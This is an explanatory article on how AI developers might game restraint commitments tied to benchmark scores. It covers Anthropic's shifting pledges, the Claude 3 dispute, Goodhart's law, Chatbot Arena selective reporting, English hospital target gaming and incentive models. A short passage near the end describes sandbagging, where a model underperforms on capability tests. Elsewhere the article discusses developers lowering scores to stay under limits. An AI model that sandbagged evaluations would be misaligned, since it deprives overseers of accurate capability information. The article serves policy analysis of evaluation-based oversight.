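# Gaming of AI restraint commitments tied to benchmark scores

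## Promises to hold back that depend on a measured score

Some companies that build advanced AI have promised to slow down under certain conditions, and others have come under pressure to make the same promise. A restraint commitment is a developer's promise to delay, limit or add safeguards to its work when a stated condition holds. That condition can be a test result, such as the developer's model outscoring every rival's or exceeding a score that people consider dangerous.

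When a score decides whether a company has to stop, the company has a reason to care about the score itself. It can keep its promise as intended, by building less capable AI. It can also game the promise by doing poorly on the test that counts and well elsewhere, publishing less than it knows, or campaigning for a different test. The company then meets the wording of its commitment while its AI keeps getting more capable. Even an honest engineering team will plan around a threshold it knows about.

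### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring them, usually as a percentage. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to draw out what the model can do. Two careful teams can therefore test the same model and publish different scores.

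A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing new models when most of them get nearly every question right. Partly for this reason, some organisations combine many benchmark scores into one number, called a composite index. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an internal version (AECI).

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer's models have reached at a given time, and a developer's lead is how far its best model is ahead of the best model of any rival. Both are hard to measure because developers train and use models for weeks or months before releasing them. The frontier that outsiders can see therefore lags behind the real one, and a company that knows its own unreleased models still has to guess at its rivals'.

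### Three forms of commitment

A lead rule commits a developer to restraint if it scores above its rivals, by any amount or by a stated margin. A ceiling rule applies if the developer passes a fixed score, whatever its rivals have scored. A developer can also accept a duty that starts each time one of its models advances the frontier. The duty applies to that model for a set time or until some task is done, even if a rival overtakes the model the next day.

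Suppose developer A's best model scores 150 on some index and developer B's best scores 148. Under a lead rule with no margin, A has to hold back now. If B then releases a model that scores 155, A no longer has to hold back, although its own model is no safer than before. Under a ceiling rule set at 160, neither company has to do anything yet, and each will have to stop at 160 regardless of what the other does. If A has instead accepted a duty for models that advance the frontier, then after B's release that duty applies in full to a new A model that scores 156 but not to one that scores 154.

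People who want a lead rule fear that the company in front makes everyone else hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that the leading company has the most power to pull competitors towards safer practices, in what he calls a Race to the Top. If so, a safety-minded developer that follows a lead rule loses some influence as well as some revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unpersuaded, and points to Amodei's concession that a company can run this race from second place.

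A ceiling rule is meant for models that are dangerous no matter who owns them or who is ahead in the race, such as one that can walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The newest of these promises covers models that advance the frontier, and it is aimed at the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the main example, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" to improve later ones.

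### Anthropic's early statements

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and for its first few years many people in AI safety believed that it had accepted something like a lead rule. The published basis for that belief is thin. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to deploy Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

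This expresses a wish and describes one past decision, but it includes no benchmark, margin or promise about future releases. The decision does follow the logic of a lead rule, though, because Anthropic held the model back while it was far ahead and released it when others had nearly caught up.

In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter remarked that Claude seemed to have come out while it was still ahead of any public model. The commenter could reconcile this with a policy of not leading only by supposing that other companies had equally good models in private. So even in this early case, whether Anthropic had kept to the policy depended on whether the frontier included private models. The same commenter gave, from memory, an Anthropic employee's account of the strategy. The company wanted to be close enough to the leaders for its research to matter, but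 not "at the actual front of the pack", where it would speed up the race.

The stronger version of the promise comes from private conversations. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that the writer Gwern Branwen had the same impression, and that this was "not a hard public commitment". A participant in another forum discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, wrote that senior staff had given people the impression that Anthropic would stay behind or at the frontier, "although nobody has quotes".

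A promise to stay at the frontier allows a company to match its rivals and occasionally edge past them, which a promise to stay behind the frontier does not. People also had different impressions of what Anthropic had promised. One employee recalled looking into the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art.

### The dispute over Claude 3

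Anthropic released the Claude 3 family on March 4, 2024. In its launch post, the company said that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Claude 3 Opus, beat its peers on most of the common tests. Anthropic's table showed Opus slightly ahead of its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-4, on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge (86.8% against 86.4%). The lead was larger on the MATH set of competition problems (60.1% against 52.9%), and larger still on the programming test HumanEval (84.9% against 67.0%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (50.4% against 35.7%).

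To people who had heard the private version of the promise, this looked like a clear breach. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never made the promise, and that Opus had not moved the frontier much because Anthropic had compared it with the wrong version of GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures came largely from the original March 2023 model, but OpenAI had since released a newer version, gpt-4-1106-preview. One defender argued that Opus did worse than the newer version, and that only its GPQA result stood out against the original.

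The argument about the original model understates Opus's lead of almost 18 points in programming. The argument about the newer model is better, because Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its table that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. But those engineers had optimised their prompts for the tests, so some of the difference came from elicitation and not from the model. Anthropic's table did not offer a fair comparison, which would have needed the same work on prompts for both models.

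Critics had a reply that did not depend on the scores. If Opus was a real advance, Anthropic had broken its word. Even if it was not, Anthropic had advertised it as one, and rivals react to the advertising when deciding how fast to move. This seems right, and it is a problem for any lead rule that only looks at measured capability, because a company can speed up a race without being ahead in it.

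On the evidence, Anthropic broke no published promise in March 2024. Whether it broke a private one depends on what "meaningfully" meant, and nobody had settled in advance which tests would count, which version of a rival's model to use, or how large a margin was too large. Opus was clearly ahead of the 2023 version of GPT-4, but its lead over the version customers could use that week was debatable. If the recollections of the private talks are accurate, Anthropic benefited from a promise too vague for anyone to hold it to.

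### From a ceiling to a leader clause

Anthropic's formal written commitment during this period, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first issued in September 2023, was closer to a ceiling rule. In the executive summary of the May 2025 edition, the company described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that Anthropic would therefore pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. This commitment did not depend on what rivals were doing.

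The levels, however, described dangerous abilities, not scores. The early policy tied them to particular tests, but Anthropic gave that up in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company worried that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or signal danger too soon. From then on, its staff had to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, which became harder as the models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

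Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the change, says the old policy had always let Anthropic revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic had allowed people to see the policy as a binding promise to stop even if others did not.

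The current edition, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. An appendix on competitors contains the clause that most resembles a lead rule, under the label "Anthropic in the lead". It has two conditions. Anthropic must have developed, or be about to develop, what it calls a highly capable model, and it must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and makes this promise:

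> We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this

The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The duty to delay starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence about what its competitors will soon be able to do, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these scenarios has arisen. Because the duty never starts without clear evidence, this uncertainty makes delay less likely. Anthropic says that it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but pausing then would be optional.

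Another clause applies when every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can show strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, and delay until it does. Neither clause requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the rewrite was about.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which is defined without a benchmark. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly involve automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, while a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.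 This doubling is hard to measure because the comparison is partly with the pace Anthropic would have expected without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic adjusted the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The judgment had been close for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,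 calculated from the unredacted version that the company's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by mid-July.

The first condition of the leader clause may now hold, depending on how soon those future models arrive. Zinner notes that the filing gives no date. The second condition is harder to satisfy because Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else will not reach the same point soon, while all of them keep their strongest work private.

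### The turn to pacing in autumn 2026

By then the debate had moved from single companies to pacing the whole industry, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in mid-September, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that they then seek an understanding with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably, but warned that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed, and Amodei credits it with advocating similar steps on evaluators across the industry. On October 19 Anthropic published a roadmap that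 included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the plan as extending the debate from dangerous releases to the speed of research. On November 30, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Later that day, in another essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up.

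Only Altman and Brockman's proposal puts forward a metric for the whole industry. Amodei names none in the three steps of his September plan or in the five principles he lists in November. The 14-day wait depends on whether a model "advances the frontier", which is not a score. Amodei's account of the White House Accord concerns evaluators' access, not test results. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that did not.

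## Goodhart's law when the score is a limit instead of a goal

Altman and Brockman's proposal would use a single number, perplexity, to limit how far a whole industry may go. Governments and managers have relied on single numbers many times, and those numbers have often stopped measuring what they were chosen to measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes how he arrived at Goodhart's law. The Bank of England, which he had joined in 1968, asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict people's demand for money. It seemed they could, for both a narrow measure of money and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank came to prefer the broad measure for gauging monetary conditions, and it used his result as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on bank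 lending in 1971.

Within a couple of years the equation for broad money had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart thinks much of the reason was the new freedom itself, because banks now competed for deposits by paying more interest, and money flowed in faster than the equation predicted. The equation for narrow money kept working. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the central bank's preferred measure almost always broke down most.

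Goodhart turned this into a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the most quoted wording, a pattern that someone has observed in statistics usually breaks down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point, probably a little earlier, about the numbers that guide social policy. He wrote that the more people rely on such a number for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the likelier the number is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it should help people to monitor. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

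Goodhart describes a correlation that fails when an authority uses it for control, even if nobody cheats. Campbell adds that people corrupt the indicator, and that their efforts damage the activity it was meant to monitor, as when a school drops whatever is not in the exam. Strathern's version is the broadest, but it omits any explanation of why the measure goes bad. It also refers to a target, which is a number somebody is trying to reach. A restraint commitment sets a limit, and Goodhart's phrase "control purposes" covers limits as well as targets.

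### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It describes a regulator who cannot observe their goal directly and so acts on a proxy, a measurement that usually goes along with the goal. For a restraint commitment, the goal is low danger and the proxy is a low score.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A score is the true ability plus some random error, so anyone who selects by score also selects by error. Suppose a ceiling rule sets the limit at 160, and a developer has five versions of a model whose true ability is 161. If the test is typically off by about three points in either direction, one or two of the five will probably score below 160. The developer can then release one of those, even though its true ability is above the limit.

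Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, says it seems the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, since one can "just use Bayes", meaning estimate the error and allow for it. Both views are partly right. A rule-maker who knows how noisy the test is can set the limit at 155, which would stop nearly all models whose true score is 161, but also most whose true score is 157.

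*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when scores reach a range that nobody had data on when they chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An AI example would be a lead rule that lets a developer stay up to five points ahead of its rivals on some exam. The rule would allow a lead of 60% to 55% and also a lead of 99% to 94%. In the first case the two models are about equally unreliable, but in the second the rival makes six times as many mistakes. If a job takes twenty steps of that difficulty in a row, and the mistakes are independent, the 99% model finishes it about 82% of the time and the 94% model about 29%.

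*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between a score and the danger it is meant to track. Under today's commitments, developers regulate themselves. Suppose a developer worried about biological weapons removes virology papers from its training data, and its model's score on a virology test falls below the ceiling. The score used to be a good sign of danger because factual knowledge and general problem-solving skill rose together as models grew. Removing the papers cut the knowledge but left the skill, and a model with a search engine may be able to look up the missing facts.

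*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In one form, the regulator's incentive creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant name this form after the (possibly mythical) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Someone changes a cause of the score that the regulator never thought about because it had always stayed constant. Elicitation effort fits this description well. When high scores only brought praise, developers had good reason to test their models as thoroughly as they could, and readers could take that effort for granted. A promise to hold back above a score of 160 gives developers a reason to try less hard.

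Only the adversarial variant requires someone who wants to get around the rule, and even that person may do it without lying. In the other three, a company can truthfully say that nobody gamed anything, even though outsiders can no longer judge from its score how dangerous the model is.

### The upward pull and the downward pull

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator permits whatever scores at or above a threshold, as a university does with exam marks. A restraint commitment instead permits whatever scores at or below a threshold. The algebra is almost the same, with a minus sign in front of the score. However, a developer can lower a score just by leaving work out, whereas raising one takes work.

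Limits can lose their effect over time, just as targets can. Britain's main banks had been under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939, and by Goodhart's account the controls became less and less effective as lending bypassed them. At the end of 1973 the government wanted slower growth in money without higher interest rates, so the Bank of England went back to a limit, this time on the growth of interest-bearing deposits, which Goodhart's colleagues called the corset. It worked rather well at first, and growth in broad money slowed rapidly. A limit can therefore work for a while even when everyone subject to it knows exactly what it is.

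Unlike those banks, a developer under a restraint commitment also has a reason to want high scores, because it uses the same scores to sell its models, raise money and recruit staff.

A developer gains by lowering its model's score to the limit if restraint would cost more, in delayed sales, extra safeguards and ground lost to rivals, than the points given up are worth. In an invented example, the limit is 160, each published point is worth $20 million, and restraint costs $150 million. A developer whose model's honest score is 165 loses $100 million by publishing 160 but saves $150 million, so it gains $50 million. If the honest score is 170, publishing 160 loses $200 million, and the developer does better to publish the true score and accept restraint. The break-even point is 7.5 points above the limit. The risk of discovery also reduces the gain from scoring low, and an expected penalty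 of $60 million would be enough to make the first developer publish 165.

By this reasoning, the temptation to score low is strongest just above the limit. Below the limit, only the usual temptation to exaggerate remains. The temptation to score low also grows when customers can judge a model by trying it, because a higher published score is then worth less. Nothing counters it while a model stays inside the company, where no customer sees the score. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers this situation, because it restricts the company's own use of new models to build later ones.

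The incentives are slightly different under lead rules, because coming first has value beyond the points themselves. Under a lead rule with no margin, a developer gains that value and must start holding back at the same moment. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, no published commitment attached a restriction to first place, and the company advertised its best scores. A rule that required very little restraint would probably lead to the same behaviour. A stricter rule would hold back more AI if developers obeyed it honestly, but it would also give them more to gain from a low score.

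### How scores have responded so far

The best-documented case of AI developers chasing a score involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

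"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that the site let a few favoured developers test many unnamed variants in private and publish only the score they liked. In March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The site also did not guarantee that the public could use the version it ranked, and the study cites press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick on this point. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from testing these variants.

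To measure how much repeated attempts can raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is expected from chance, and a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from luck. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

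The researchers also tested the effect of training for the leaderboard. They tuned the same small model three times, with data from the site making up none, 30% or 70% of the mix. Another AI model then compared each version's answers with a rival model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site. The tuned model's win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% without the site's data to 42.7% with the smaller share and 49.9% with the larger. Scores on the academic exam MMLU did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

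Developers clearly valued first place. Google took the top spot on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google retook it on November 21 with another model. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could do this without testing several variants at once. At the time, the developer in first place had no duty to hold back.

By 2026 attention had moved to agentic benchmarks, which give a model tools and a long task, such as fixing a fault in a large program. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the figures that four companies published in one week of September. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. These scores do not give a reliable ranking, because the companies ran their tests under different and only partly disclosed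 conditions and copied many of their rivals' figures from elsewhere. A company can test its new model with the latest software and the highest settings, then compare the result with a competitor's older figure.

The score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that controls which tools the model has, how long it may work and what happens after a failure. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points through the harness, without changing the model.

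Marie also found large gaps on another benchmark, AutomationBench, where Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie attributes this to some difference in the test version, harness, budget or scoring. Boasting seems an unlikely cause, since Anthropic sells the model and reported the lower figure. If a ceiling rule had set the limit at 40%, Opus 5 would have been well below it on Anthropic's figure and well above it on Meta's, and Anthropic could have quoted its own figure in good faith.

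Some writers think AI makes the problem worse than it is in schools or hospitals. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that models adapt directly to evaluations because benchmarks feed straight into the reward that training maximises. Training finds what scores well by trial and error, whereas a teacher has to work out what the examiners want. The essay seems right that this makes adaptation faster, but it overstates how automatic the process is, because people at the company still choose what to reward.

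All of this evidence concerns inflated scores, or differences between tests with no clear motive behind them. None of it shows a developer lowering a score to stay under a limit, so it supports that possibility only by analogy. The analogy is good for the mechanics. A company that can enter the same model twice and keep the 1069 can also keep the 1052, and a tester can lower a score by ten points by leaving out a harness that adds ten. The analogy is less certain for motive, because developers have been rewarded for high scores for years and have very little experience of rules that punish them, so there has been little chance to see how they would behave under such rules.

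### What English hospitals did

Public services offer a longer record, including cases where people gained by holding their performance down. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studies the targets that the British government set for the National Health Service in England. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital, ambulance service and similar body, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shame and dismissal.

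Three distortions caused by targets were familiar from Soviet factories. A *threshold effect* is crowding around the required level, as weak performers improve to reach it and strong ones have a reason to slip back. A *ratchet effect* appears when officials base next year's target on this year's result, so that a manager who does too well gets a harder target. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise Soviet director therefore met the plan by "105 per cent, but never 125". *Output distortion* means hitting the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures.

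The clearest case involved ambulances, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some services managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In unaltered records, the number of calls fell fairly smoothly as response times got longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, apparently because someone had changed times between eight and nine minutes to meet the target. Services also tended to meet the 75% target without going much beyond it, and some had allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, where it was easier to arrive in time.

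The ambulance service's falsified response times are a closer parallel to a restraint commitment than anything on Chatbot Arena, because the service changed the times to get them below a fixed limit. Inspectors caught this by looking at the distribution of response times across thousands of calls. A ceiling on AI scores would apply to a few companies with a few models a year, which is too few for a spike just below the limit to stand out.

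Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some kept arrivals waiting outside in ambulances until staff were sure of meeting the deadline. Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% reported this in a survey. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They add that nobody audited the data systematically, and that the officials who would have had to look for gaming had an interest in not finding it.

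The targets also did some good. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. The share of patients on the list waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood say they cannot tell how much of the English improvement was real. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a later study by the health economist Graham Cookson, which found that the targets did reduce waiting but worsened other aspects of quality, such as readmissions.

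For AI, a threshold effect would mean that developers with weaker models treat a ceiling of 160 as an official statement that 159 is safe, and that developers with stronger models lower their scores to 159. Output distortion would mean progress in capabilities that the chosen metric does not measure.

The ratchet is trickier because it can work in either direction. If regulators tighten the limit whenever progress is faster than they expected, a developer has the same reason as the Soviet director to report modest gains. If they instead allow each year's models to score ten points more than last year's best, a high score this year raises next year's limit, so the developer has a reason to exaggerate. Bevan and Hood warn that it is hard to avoid both the ratchet and crowding, since basing targets on past results worsens the first and setting one standard for everybody worsens the second.

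### Gaming and its lookalikes

Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes meeting the target while defeating its purpose and letting performance decline where no target applies. Their typical gamer, the "reactive gamer", broadly shares the aims of the people who set the targets, but games those targets when given a reason and an opportunity. A developer can therefore be sincere about safety and still game its safety commitment. Bevan and Hood also expect gaming to spread as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

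Measurement error, unlike gaming, is unintentional. The English hospitals had plenty of it, partly because many of their computer systems were older than the targets. Error alone would make some models' scores too high and others too low, while gaming a ceiling would lower scores, mostly those near the limit. An outsider cannot tell error from gaming in a single score, such as 26.9% for Opus 5, without knowing how the company ran the test and whether it would have run it differently without a limit.

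In an open breach, the company openly passes the limit and carries on. This may be worse for safety than gaming, but it leaves the measure intact, and critics know what to object to. Changing the promise in public, as Anthropic did in February 2026, differs from both because people can argue about the new terms. Inventing a score is a hidden breach. Bevan and Hood count data manipulation as a way of gaming a target, but a developer that fabricates a result has broken its promise under any reading of the rule, while one that picks a convenient test may not have.

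Finally, a model's training may lead it to do worse on a test than it could, even though nobody at the company intended this. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they also use the word when developers lower a score on purpose. When it is unintended, an honest company can publish a score that is too low, believe it, and keep using the model as though it were below the limit. Stricter penalties for gaming would not help, because the company did not choose to lower the score.

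## Staying just under rivals while gaining elsewhere

A developer under a lead rule must not outscore its rivals on the tests the rule names. It can comply by building weaker AI, or by shifting effort from the abilities those tests measure (tracked capabilities) to the ones they don't (untracked capabilities). If it stops at its rivals' level on tracked capabilities and improves faster on untracked ones, the rule mostly changes what kind of AI it builds.

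How much effort shifts depends on whether work on one kind of capability makes work on the other harder or easier. Economists worked out the general problem in the 1990s, using schoolteachers as the main example.

### A model of work with several parts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage when pay for results ought to motivate them better. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them. Pay is a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to each measure. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the added burden. That burden can depend on how much the worker is already doing on other tasks.

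Standard exams measure how well pupils have learned basic skills, but not whether they can think for themselves. Suppose a school pays teachers for exam results. If basic skills and higher-order thinking compete for the same hours, teachers will cut back on thinking. If teaching one makes the other easier to teach, pupils get more of both. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay for exam results:

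rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking rises as a teacher does more of it. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the exam and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay.

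If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 20 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the numerator is zero, and the school should pay nothing for exam results, even though it values and can measure them. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5 instead, the numerator is 20, twice what basic skills are worth alone, because paying for exam results also leads teachers to spend more effort on teaching thinking. The formula assumes that teachers do some of this teaching without extra pay.

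Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can get more of a task either by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less rewarding. A restraint commitment that caps tracked capabilities makes work on them less rewarding. If tracked and untracked capabilities compete for resources, the cap therefore encourages work on the untracked ones, whether or not anyone at the company means to get around it.

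### What a cap does to one developer

Suppose a developer can add x units of tracked capability and y units of untracked capability this year. Each unit is worth 12 to it, and the total cost is (x² + y²)/2 + sxy. The squared terms make each further unit cost more than the last. The number s, which is C₁₂ in the earlier formula, is positive if the two kinds of work compete for the same chips and engineers, and negative if progress on one helps the other.

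One more unit of untracked capability costs about y + sx, so the developer keeps adding units until y + sx = 12. Likewise, for tracked capability, x + sy = 12. With s = 0.5, both equations hold at x = y = 8. If a restraint commitment then limits x to 2, the developer can still choose y freely and raises it to 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11. It has given up six units of tracked capability and gained three of untracked capability.

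With s = 0, the developer picks 12 each of tracked and untracked progress without the cap, and untracked progress (y) stays at 12 with the cap. With s = −0.5, it picks 24 of each without the cap, and y falls to 13 with the cap because the developer has lost most of the tracked progress that made untracked progress easier.

| s | x and y without a cap | y with x capped at 2 | Total capability gained, before and after | Developer's net gain, before and after |
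|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 each | 11 | 16, then 13 | 96, then 82.5 |
| 0 | 12 each | 12 | 24, then 14 | 144, then 94 |
| −0.5 | 24 each | 13 | 48, then 15 | 288, then 106.5 |

The same cap therefore raises untracked capability, leaves it unchanged or cuts it nearly in half, depending on s. Total capability falls in every row, even where the developer shifts effort. If all capability is equally dangerous, then, substitution weakens this cap but doesn't make it useless. But untracked capability may be more dangerous. With s = 0.5, if each untracked unit is twice as dangerous as a tracked one, the cap doesn't reduce the danger at all, because it is 8 + 2 × 8 = 24 before and 2 + 2 × 11 = 24 after. If untracked units are three times as dangerous, the cap increases the danger.

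In the last column, the developer loses 13.5 to the cap when s = 0.5 and 181.5 when s = −0.5. The developer is therefore most tempted to publish a low score where the cap holds back the most capability.

### Whether benchmark scores all rise together

One could reply that this worry about untracked capabilities is mostly theoretical, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. If so, a developer cannot hold down its tracked scores without holding down nearly everything else. In the example, this would mean that s is well below zero.

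Scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks, using a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different fields. A model's maths score therefore predicts its coding performance almost as well as it predicts its performance on another maths test.

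Other researchers have used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for many test scores. It goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores between models. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put the figure at 65.6%. In human testing it is typically 40–60%.

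Scores on different tests are correlated partly because models improve over time. Models from 2025 beat models from 2020 on almost everything, so any tests given to both will look closely related. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five well-known tests, and still explained 77% after removing the upward trend over time. The general factor therefore doesn't just reflect newer models being better.

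The factor may be getting weaker. On a set of four tests, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. But the last group has only four models, far too few to be sure of a decline.

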